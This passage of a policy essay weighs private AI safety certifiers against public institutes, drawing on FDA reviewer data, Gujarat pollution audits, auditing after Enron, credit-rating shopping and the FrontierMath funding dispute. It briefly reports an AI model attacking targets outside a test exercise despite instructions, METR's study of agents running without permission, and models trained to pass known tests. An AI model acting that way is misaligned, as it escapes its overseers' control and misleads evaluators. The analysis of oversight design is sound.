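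Ball's stronger argument is that legislatures may not pay for the work. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties support its mission, yet it lacks the money to do its job properly and relies on outdated computer systems. AI testing in the United States is also underfunded. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's yearly budget. By contrast, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the British government planned to give AISI an additional £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms that the Chancellor included the money in his Budget.

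Private certifiers would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, and rules on conflicts of interest would limit what they could offer. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Ball suggests that private certifiers might need similar divestment rules, or a cap on the proportion of staff with industry experience. Stricter rules would reduce what a certifier gains from being private.

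AISI's main weakness is its lack of regulatory power. According to The Star, its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, although the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have a legal right to see the relevant records. Congress could give a public agency the same right, so this advantage comes from the statute, not from private ownership.

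Ball also argues that companies would trust a neutral private body with commercial secrets more readily than a regulator that might use them in an enforcement case. This is plausible, since AISI gets early access to models partly because it cannot punish anyone. But a certifier that could report its clients to the government would lose some of that trust.

### Changing a test without changing the law

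A legislature that writes a test into law has to amend the law whenever the test becomes outdated. Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute" and lets licensed certifiers improve their methods. If a new model can defeat a test, the certifier can replace the test without waiting for Congress.

A public body can do this too if the law leaves the methods to its judgement. AISI did so in its study of GPT-6 Astra. After the model attacked targets outside the exercise, the researchers gave it stricter instructions that confined it to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reported that even then the model sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Ball doubts that government agencies will be early users of the AI tools that good testing requires, but AISI used language models to simulate the whole environment for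 this study.

AISI can revise its tests freely partly because its results have no automatic legal effect. A licensed certifier would have less freedom because the FRONTIER Act would tie it to the testing plan that earned its licence. The licensing agency would have to decide whether a new test counts as an update to that plan or a departure from it, and a cautious certifier would ask the agency before making the change.

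Building a good test can take longer than getting permission to use it. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 per run. A private certifier would have the same difficulty predicting what the next model can do, since freedom from legislation doesn't help with that.

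Examiners have little time to build tests. The AI Security Institute found that recent openly available models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An examiner that needs five months to build a test may therefore finish it after the capability it measures has spread beyond a few companies.

The European Union's experience shows that private bodies can be slow as well. The EU left the technical detail of its AI Act to private standards organisations. The standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems that those standards were meant to support. Because private bodies were already doing much of the technical work, the delay is better evidence against making everyone wait for one agreed standard than it is for private provision as such. In a regulatory market, a certifier with a workable method could apply for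 a licence while others were still developing theirs. The licensing agency would then have to judge that method without an agreed standard to measure it against.

China moved faster without private regulators or competition between them. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a state-authorised standards body had turned them into numerical tests. Hadfield and Clark link this speed to a one-party state's ability to intervene directly in companies, a power a democratic government may not want.

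Private certifiers have a clearer advantage across borders. Hadfield and Clark describe an international effort to harmonise medical device regulation that began in 1992 and failed after twenty years, largely because governments could not coordinate the necessary changes to their laws. A regulatory market would not need that coordination, because each government would license certifiers separately.

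### The FDA's private reviewers

In 1997, Congress created a programme that lets private reviewers assess some medical devices for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress wanted to make the agency's 510(k) process quicker and more efficient, according to FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status*. In that process, the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

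The maker of an eligible device may apply through a private reviewer accredited by the FDA. The reviewer examines the application, asks the maker to correct any deficiencies and sends the application to the FDA with a recommendation. By law, the FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision, not counting time spent waiting for answers to its questions. The FDA can also withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. It lists one withdrawal, in August 2021, five months after it gave notice.

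The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers the three fiscal years to September 2025. The averages in the table are for files the FDA cleared or refused.

| Fiscal year | Files accepted | Average days with the private reviewer | Average days with the FDA | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 128 | 31 | 158 |
| 2024 | 68 | 121 | 29 | 149 |
| 2025 | 67 | 87 | 27 | 113 |

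The figures do not add up exactly because the FDA rounded them. The improvement in 2025 may shrink, since 17 of that year's files were still waiting for a decision when the FDA compiled the report, and the slowest files are the last to enter the figures.

The FDA's part took about a month, and the private stage took roughly three to four months, including the time makers needed to correct their applications. The programme saves FDA staff some work, but a maker still waits for two organisations. The report covers only applications that went through private reviewers, so it does not show whether those makers would have waited longer at the FDA.

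Use of the programme has remained low. The FDA accepted 406 files from private reviewers over an earlier 60-month period, or about 81 a year, according to In Compliance Magazine. In the three years to September 2025, the average was about 71 a year. Two of the seven reviewers in the FDA's latest report, Regulatory Technology Services and Third Party Review Group, handled 204 of that period's 212 files.

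The reviewers recommended clearance in all 194 cases that had reached an outcome. The FDA asked for more information 48 times, about once for every four applications. It cleared 170 devices and refused five, and most of the remaining applications were withdrawn. The reviewers may have been lenient, or they may have persuaded makers to fix or abandon weak applications before the FDA saw them. In either case, a reviewer that always recommends clearance gives the FDA little help in deciding which applications need a closer look.

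FDA staff also repeated some of the private reviewers' work. Citeline's *Third-Party Review*, a trade press article, describes a plan to eliminate substantial second reviews for almost all eligible devices within three years. The FDA probably would not have needed this target if its staff had already been accepting most private reviews as they stood. The performance report does not count repeated reviews, so it cannot show whether the FDA met the target. Its figures on time and volume give little sign that the programme succeeded, and Citeline's *FDA Reattempts Guidance On Third-Party 510(k) Review Program* described the programme's record since 1997 as "lackluster".

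Private review saves time only if the agency is willing to rely on it. The FRONTIER Act avoids the FDA's double review because no official has to approve an IVO's finding before a developer releases a model. This removes a cause of delay, but also the step at which the FDA caught five devices that its private reviewers had recommended. Rechecking a sample of assessments would preserve some of that protection without making every developer wait for a second review.

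### Paying for better tests

Hadfield and Clark want a market mainly because it would attract investment. They cite a 2024 estimate that only 2 per cent of AI research concerned safety. If the law required developers to buy examinations, certifiers could expect a steady income, and investors could back several approaches in the hope that one or two would succeed. A government would find it harder to spend public money on projects when most of them will fail.

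Banking offers a partial precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required far more reports and stress tests from banks. The banks wanted to automate this work, and private suppliers developed much of the software, using large-scale data analysis and machine learning. New legal duties can therefore create a market for new technology.

However, Hadfield and Clark point out that these suppliers mostly turned existing rules into software, which banks bought to comply more cheaply. An AI certifier would sell an examination that might show its client's product is unsafe, and a developer has less reason to pay extra for a test that finds more faults. A legal duty guarantees that developers will buy an examination, but only the licensing agency can require that examination to be better.

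The FDA's programme shows how little business a voluntary scheme can generate. A company that reviews two or three devices a year has neither the money nor the incentive to invent a better method. Using California's approved certifiers is also voluntary, so investors cannot count on much demand there unless customers or insurers start asking for certificates. The FRONTIER Act would provide more reliable demand, though only from very large developers.

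Public money can also pay for new methods. AISI offers many of its evaluation tools free to other researchers, including a testing program called Inspect. In February 2026 it announced that total funding for its Alignment Project, which gives research grants, had reached £27 million with the help of new partners. Given this record, Hadfield and Clark's claim that innovation in regulatory technology is "just not what the public sector is good at" is too sweeping. A private certifier that invents a better test has a commercial reason to keep it secret, so its discovery may help the rest of the field less.

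Private ownership allows investors to fund a certifier, and competition pressures it to spend the money well. A certifier with guaranteed customers and no rivals could simply keep the money, but if it has rivals, it risks losing clients to a company that has found a cheaper or less disruptive method.

### Why have more than one examiner

Ball objects that most people assume regulation must be a government monopoly, although they distrust monopolies almost everywhere else. A single examiner can be slow and expensive because developers have nowhere else to go. It may also keep using the method it trained its staff in and built its reputation on, even after a better one appears. Nobody can tell how much it misses, because there is no other examiner's work to compare with its own. These objections apply to a private monopoly as much as to a public agency.

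Ball expects competition to restrain the gradual growth of rules and compliance costs. It would also let certifiers specialise. One might examine start-ups that build AI agents on other companies' models, while another might focus on openly published models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

Nobody yet knows which AI safety tests work, so the best reason to have several examiners is to avoid relying on one method. Even a capable examiner can easily make a mistake, as Zero Energy shows. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to the simulated network than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the error and plans to correct it in future versions. It also warns that tests based on past incidents can miss new kinds of failure. If every developer relied on the same examiner, a gap in its methods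 would weaken the testing of all their models.

Having several certifiers does not by itself show which one is best. The FDA publishes separate figures for its two busiest outside reviewers. In 2024, files that went through Regulatory Technology Services took an average of 134 days in total, against 184 for Third Party Review Group. The following year Third Party Review Group was faster, at 88 days against 127, though some of that year's cases were unfinished. A device maker that wants a fast review can use these figures, but they are little guide to the quality of the reviews, and a company's times may be longer because it received harder files.

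Comparing the quality of two AI certifiers requires both to examine the same model. This will rarely happen in a market where each developer hires only one, unless the licensing agency orders a second examination. Such comparisons are also possible without letting developers choose their certifiers. A government could license several certifiers and assign them to developers, or public institutes in different countries could test the same model with different methods. Either arrangement would provide a second opinion and some protection against one examiner's blind spots. Letting developers choose adds commercial pressure to work quickly and cheaply.

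## What happens when the examined firm pays the examiner

A developer that can choose its certifier can also decide not to hire it again. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal think tank LawAI, calls this a key flaw in the IVO model, because developers "would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them". LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. Hadfield and Clark accept that developers pay their certifiers, and trust the licensing agency to expel certifiers that are lenient with their clients. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on how much a certifier gains from leniency and how likely the agency is to notice.

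### When leniency pays

Suppose a certifier has found a weakness in a client's model and must decide whether to report it in full or play it down. A certifier that cares only about money will play it down when

(r_L − r_H) × V > p × L

Here r_L is the chance that the client hires the certifier again after a lenient report, and r_H is the chance after an honest one. V is the value of the future contracts, p is the chance that someone detects the leniency, and L is what the certifier loses if that happens. The left side is the extra business the certifier can expect from leniency, and the right side is the expected penalty.

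Some invented figures show how the condition works. A client will rehire the certifier with a probability of 95 per cent after a lenient report and 60 per cent after an honest one. Future contracts are worth $10 million, and a certifier caught being lenient loses $40 million. Leniency therefore raises the expected value of future contracts by 35 per cent of $10 million, or $3.5 million. If the agency catches 5 per cent of lenient reports, the expected penalty is only $2 million, so leniency is more profitable even though the penalty is four times the value of the future contracts. If it catches 10 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $4 million and honesty is more profitable. The break-even detection rate is 8.75 per cent.

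The fee for the current examination does not appear in the condition because the certifier receives it whatever it reports. A ban on paying by result, such as those in SB 813 and in the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance auditors, therefore has a limited effect. It stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, which would add to the left side of the condition, but it leaves r_L, r_H and V unchanged. A developer can still pay the agreed fee for a damning report and hire another certifier next year, and the certifier knows this while writing the report.

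The condition probably understates the certifier's incentive to be lenient. A superficial examination is also cheaper. If it saves the certifier $1 million, the gain from leniency in the example rises to $4.5 million, and leniency pays even when the chance of detection is 10 per cent. V also grows if other developers hear that the certifier is easy to deal with and bring it their business.

### The pollution audits of Gujarat

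The best experimental evidence on this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports on a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor, whom they choose and pay. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more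 than a formal review, so auditors had almost no chance of being caught for leniency, though the penalty was large.

Prices suggested that many auditors were not doing proper audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

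The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Random selection placed 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
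- Engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

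| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for dust and soot from their boilers, but back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors seem to have favoured readings just inside the limit because these were less likely to attract attention than implausibly clean ones. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, although some auditors still distorted their figures slightly.

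About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference. When they capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

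The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Honest reports changed the behaviour of these plants because they had reason to fear punishment. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit. An honest report on an AI model may likewise change little under the FRONTIER Act if the developer can disagree with the recommended corrections and carry on without making them.

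### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every plant under the reformed system received all four parts of the package, so the trial shows that the package worked but not how much any one part contributed, such as taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, paying the auditor centrally or checking its work. Testing each part alone would have required far more plants.

The evidence on the separate effects of two parts, the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks, is weaker. The bonuses began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had fallen during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation as soon as the bonuses started. This is consistent with the bonuses making auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. Under the old system, auditors became more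 accurate at other plants when the colleges had recently back-checked one of their clients, presumably because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

The trial is better at ruling out other explanations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and the same firms reported more violations at the reformed plants. So the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. It also did not come from the firms' extra income, which would have improved their work everywhere. Better incentives removed most of whatever bias these auditors had, which bears on an older claim by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors closely involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

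The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another, and the leniency condition supports their argument. Random assignment makes r_L and r_H equal, because the report no longer affects who gets the next contract. Yet an assigned auditor on a low fee still has a reason to skip the measurements, and without back-checks nobody would notice. If only pay rises, the auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the client. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get rehired. Rotation alone is also weak. Gujarat's three-year limit already applied under the old system, where nearly a third of readings were false, and an auditor that had to leave one plant could take its reputation to the next.

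The Gujarat trial did not test back-checks with client choice left in place, so neither supporters nor critics of the IVO model can cite it as proof of whether occasional back-checks make client-pays safe. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to AI. In Gujarat, two teams could sample the same chimney with the same equipment, and any large gap between their readings was suspicious. Two competent AI certifiers might disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate without either having been lenient. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and that results could weaken over a longer period if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

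### Company audits after Enron

Gujarat's reform was a trial. The United States changed its whole system of company auditing after a scandal, but kept the client-pays arrangement.

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The consulting work had made V much larger than the audit fees alone would have. L proved to be the whole firm, since Andersen did not survive the scandal. The risk of such a loss did not deter Andersen, which suggests that the decision-makers thought detection unlikely, or had more to lose personally from offending the client than from a disaster they would share with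 thousands of colleagues.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a private non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to decide who may audit listed companies, investigate auditors and fine them. This raised p and L. The Act also restricted the other services that an auditor may sell to a company it audits, which lowered V. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, although the choice now belongs to a committee of directors rather than the managers. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

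The board's inspectors re-examine a selection of audits and still find some in which the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, which does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspections make leniency riskier, but they cannot show how much of the remaining poor work is due to client-pays, because every listed company hires its own auditor and there is no group with assigned auditors to compare. Koivula and Tlaie say that research on auditing has found a systematic bias towards management. This fits the leniency condition but does not show how large the problem is after the reforms.

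Credit ratings allow a closer comparison, because some agencies charge the investors who use a rating and others charge the company being rated. In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues describe, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the rated companies seemed to have more business at stake, as the condition predicts when V rises. In the same year, Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side.

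The rating agencies also tried something like a ban on paying by result. In 2008 they agreed with New York's Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for ratings up front. An agency could then collect its fee before the client saw an unwelcome rating, but the client could still take its next bond to another agency.

An AI developer's directors have less reason to want a strict examiner than the directors of a company with doubtful accounts, so financial auditing is in one respect a generous comparison for AI. False accounts would hurt a company's shareholders, among others. Those shareholders ultimately pay for the audit, and directors are supposed to choose the auditor on their behalf. Most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm own no shares in its developer and have no one on its board.

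### How AI evaluators are funded now

No American law yet requires AI developers to hire a licensed certifier, so each evaluator negotiates its own terms. Some take fees from the companies whose models they test, and others refuse such fees.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. Payment may be a direct fee, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, and it never depends on the results, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). These terms already meet SB 813's payment rule, so the rule would change little.

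OpenAI also controls what its assessors publish about models it has not yet released. The contract extracts in the same document require an assessor to submit its work for written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and assessors including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports after such a review. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it has the final say over which of an assessor's findings appear in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Even an honest assessor may therefore be unable to tell the public what it found.

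METR, one of the non-profits that Hadfield and Clark name as existing testers, is funded mainly by donations. It says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But Elizabeth Barnes of METR writes that assessing AI companies' increasingly complex safety arguments requires staff who might otherwise work for those companies, so METR has to compete with them for talent without taking their money.

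The companies do give METR free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR also needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the effect of this dependence with unusual candour.

For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies could not veto the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company could remove confidential information about itself. Until it approved the release of any such information, it could also withdraw without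 the public learning that it had taken part.

METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these terms and some of its later decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting the companies' redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reasonable evaluator might make most of these choices, so an outsider would find it hard to tell courtesy from leniency.

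Refusing fees removes money from V, but it does not make V zero. For METR, V still includes access to the next model, which it needs for much of its work. By contrast, a licensed IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have a legal right to see its client's records, so its access would not depend on the client's goodwill, but its income would depend on the client's decision to retain it.

### The FrontierMath dispute

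A dispute over a mathematics test shows why the public also needs to know who is paying. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to measure what AI models can do. It is not a safety examination, but its value similarly depends on people trusting an outside tester.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored just over 25 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025). Until that day, nobody had publicly disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems and that, according to the post, they had not been told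 about OpenAI's role.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the questions and every solution except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

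Epoch's contract also required it to get permission before naming OpenAI publicly. Epoch asked before it announced the test in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But it accepted that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and it promised clearer disclosure in future.

The dispute did not establish that OpenAI had used the solutions to improve o3's score. But a reader in November could not have known that one of the companies likely to be tested owned the test. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act would address this problem by requiring IVOs to disclose their sources of funding. Others could then discount a report from a dependent certifier, but disclosure would not reduce that dependence.

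### Taking the choice away from the developer

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund for AI assessments. Each leading AI company would contribute, for example, 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million in mid-2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund.

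This removes the direct link between a favourable report and the next contract, as long as the companies cannot influence the fund's choices. That is hard to ensure while contributions are voluntary, because a company unhappy with its assessors could threaten to stop paying, and the fund might then choose assessors the company liked. It would be safer for Congress to require developers to pay into a fund controlled by the licensing agency, which would assign each developer a licensed certifier.

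Someone would then have to set the fee for an examination. In Gujarat, the researchers based it on the regulator's own charges for taking samples. Nobody has a comparable price list for testing whether a frontier model will help to make a biological weapon. The fee also partly determines how thorough the certifier is, and if it is too low, assigned certifiers will cut corners just as hired ones do.

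Assignment also reduces expertise, because a new certifier needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A fixed three-year term that the developer could neither shorten nor renew would give the certifier time to learn without giving it a reason to please the developer to keep its contract. But the developer could not replace a slow or incompetent certifier, so certifiers would have less incentive to work efficiently. The agency could restore some of that incentive by giving more assignments to certifiers whose work holds up under back-checks, much as Gujarat's bonuses rewarded accurate auditors.

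If developers keep the right to choose their examiner, back-checks have to provide most of the deterrent against leniency. A public institute would be a better second examiner than a rival IVO, which may hope to win the developer's business. The second examiner also has to find what the first one played down. With the figures used earlier, leniency stops being profitable once the chance of detection exceeds 8.75 per cent. An agency that back-checks 20 per cent of reports and recognises half of the lenient ones it checks has a 10 per cent chance of detecting leniency, which is just enough. If it recognises only 40 per cent of them, the chance falls to 8 per cent and leniency becomes profitable again.

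## Whether competition among certifiers lowers or raises standards

A certifier has a reason to be lenient whenever its client can decline to hire it again. Competition can make this worse in two ways. A developer can obtain several opinions and publish only the best, which misleads the public even if every certifier is honest and none changes its standards. Certifiers also soften their judgements because a disappointed client can go elsewhere, and this can lead to a race to the bottom. The term "certifier shopping" covers both the search for a lucky result and the search for a lenient certifier.

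Competition can also raise standards. A rival may expose a certifier's mistakes, or win clients with a stricter certificate that buyers trust more. Most of the evidence comes from credit ratings, where agencies judge how likely borrowers are to default.

### Publishing only the best result

Suppose each certifier wrongly passes an unsafe AI system 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer consults three certifiers, the chance that all three reject the system is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the developer has a 27 per cent chance of at least one pass. With five certifiers, that chance rises to 41 per cent. The developer then publishes any pass and keeps the rejections private.

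Certificates become less informative when developers can try several certifiers and hide the failures. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and certifiers wrongly pass 10 per cent of the unsafe systems and wrongly fail 10 per cent of the safe ones. If every developer consults one certifier, 10 per cent of the certified systems are unsafe. If every developer can try three and hide the failures, the figure rises to 21 per cent.

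A ban on second opinions would be unfair to a developer whose safe system failed by mistake. Compulsory disclosure of every assessment a developer commissions allows second opinions but removes most of the advantage of shopping around. An unsafe system examined by three certifiers still has a 27 per cent chance of at least one pass, but in about 24 of every 27 such cases the public also sees two failures. If users of certificates rely on the majority verdict, extra opinions make an unsafe system less likely to be accepted as safe.

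| Certifiers consulted | Unsafe system gets at least one pass | Unsafe system gets passes from a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

A developer might instead consult certifiers one at a time and stop at the first pass. If failures must be disclosed, its chance of a pass with no earlier failure on the record stays at 10 per cent, however many certifiers there are. With the error rates above, one failure and one pass cancel out, so a careful reader returns to even odds that the system is unsafe.

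Disclosure does not help people who look only at the certificate. It also misses informal shopping, in which a developer sounds out certifiers or runs their tests privately before signing a contract. A developer that fails may repair its model before trying again, in which case the later pass is genuine, so the public record would have to identify which version each certifier examined and what the developer changed between attempts.

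The calculation assumes that certifiers make independent mistakes. If they all use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same weaknesses, and a fifth opinion will add little to the first, for the developer or anyone else. Varied testing methods are one of the best reasons to have several certifiers, but they also make it more worthwhile for developers to shop among them.

SB 813 does not prevent this kind of shopping, while the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules largely prevent it for IVO assessments. Even under those rules, a developer could first pay for an unofficial trial examination and then retain the IVO whose methods suited it.

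### Why complexity makes shopping worse

Skreta and Veldkamp modelled selection in 2009. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes their model's main assumptions: rating agencies report their findings truthfully, but their information is imperfect, and some investors are naive about how issuers choose which ratings to publish. The less precise the information, the more an issuer gains by shopping for ratings.

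Even if no certifier exaggerates, the best of several scores will tend to be too high, especially for complex products. Suppose a system deserves a safety score of 60, and certifiers' scores follow a bell curve centered on 60. For a simple product, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three scores will average about 61.7. For a complex product, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three will average about 68.5 and the best of five about 71.6.

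A reader who knew that the developer had commissioned three scores could subtract the expected 8.5 points of inflation. Readers who take the published score at face value won't make this correction, and even an expert can't make it without knowing how many scores there were. Frontier models are at the complex end of the range. Requiring certifiers to be honest would not prevent the inflation.

### When one rater is better than two

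Bolton and colleagues add dishonest raters to the problem. In their model an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency receives a private, imperfect signal of which it is. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Sophisticated investors understand this conflict of interest, while trusting investors believe any rating they see. If an investment defaults and the agency is found to have lied about it, investors ignore the agency from then on.

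Issuers don't pay to publish bad ratings, so the agency inflates its ratings when the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation. This is the same leniency condition as before, except that investors impose the penalty instead of a government.

In the model, two truthful agencies leave society worse off than one, even though they give investors more information. When the two disagree, the issuer publishes only the good rating. It can then sell to trusting investors at a price that sophisticated investors won't pay, and the information in the bad rating goes unused. This result holds only if enough investors are trusting, because hiding the bad rating would achieve nothing if everyone saw through it.

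Competition does less harm than a single agency in the exceptional case where a lone agency would inflate its ratings but two competing agencies would be honest. The lone agency may have more to gain from inflating because it can charge more for a favourable rating than an agency with a rival can. This case arises only when there are few trusting investors, and it is more likely when a second rating adds little information.

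A lone agency also has more future business to lose if investors catch it lying. Bolton and colleagues explore this in a version of the model with two periods. Suppose q is the chance that a lie comes to light and w is the weight the agency gives to profits in the second period relative to the first. The agency lies in the first period when

q × w < 1

In this version, the number of agencies does not affect whether an agency stays honest, because a rival reduces what the agency can earn from lying today and the profits it is protecting by the same proportion. The only remaining effect of competition is the harm from selection, so a single agency always does better. When q is 5 per cent, an agency stays honest only if future profits matter at least twenty times as much to it as today's. For an AI certifier that examines models for very rare disasters, q could be far lower, and adding or removing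 rivals would not help much.

The model is simplified, and the three economists who built it would like to see the question studied over a longer horizon. Their conclusion also depends on what the competitors sell. In their 2007 model of banks that advise customers about the banks' own products, competition reduced overselling because each bank had to distinguish its product from its rivals'. Rating agencies are different because an issuer can buy ratings from both agencies.

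Bolton and colleagues consider two remedies. The first would require issuers to buy ratings from both agencies, so that neither could lose the sale by giving a bad one. Under the second, issuers would pay before seeing the rating, and agencies would publish every rating automatically. In the model, up-front payment removes the reason to inflate ratings, and publication prevents issuers from shopping for a better one. But an agency that already has its fee can save money by doing careless work, so they also want regulators to oversee its methods. The bans on payment by result in SB 813 and in the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit are only part of this package.

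Requiring two examinations has a drawback for honest developers. With the 10 per cent error rates used earlier, an unsafe system would pass two independent certifiers only 1 per cent of the time, but a safe system would fail at least one of them 19 per cent of the time. The law would therefore need a way to settle disagreements between certifiers.

In the model, an issuer with a bad rating can also restructure its investment just enough to get a good one. The effort is pure waste because its only purpose is to attract trusting investors. An AI developer might similarly train a system that refuses the questions in a known test but still answers slightly different ones. The comparison fails when the developer's changes really make the system safer, since the examination is meant to encourage such changes.

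### Friendly and sceptical certifiers

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) assumes that users are harder to fool. A sponsor, such as an inventor or company, wants users to adopt its idea and looks for a certifier to endorse it. In the model, certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the sponsor and how much they care about quality for users. The sponsor picks a certifier, the certifier examines the proposal, and the users decide whether to adopt it.

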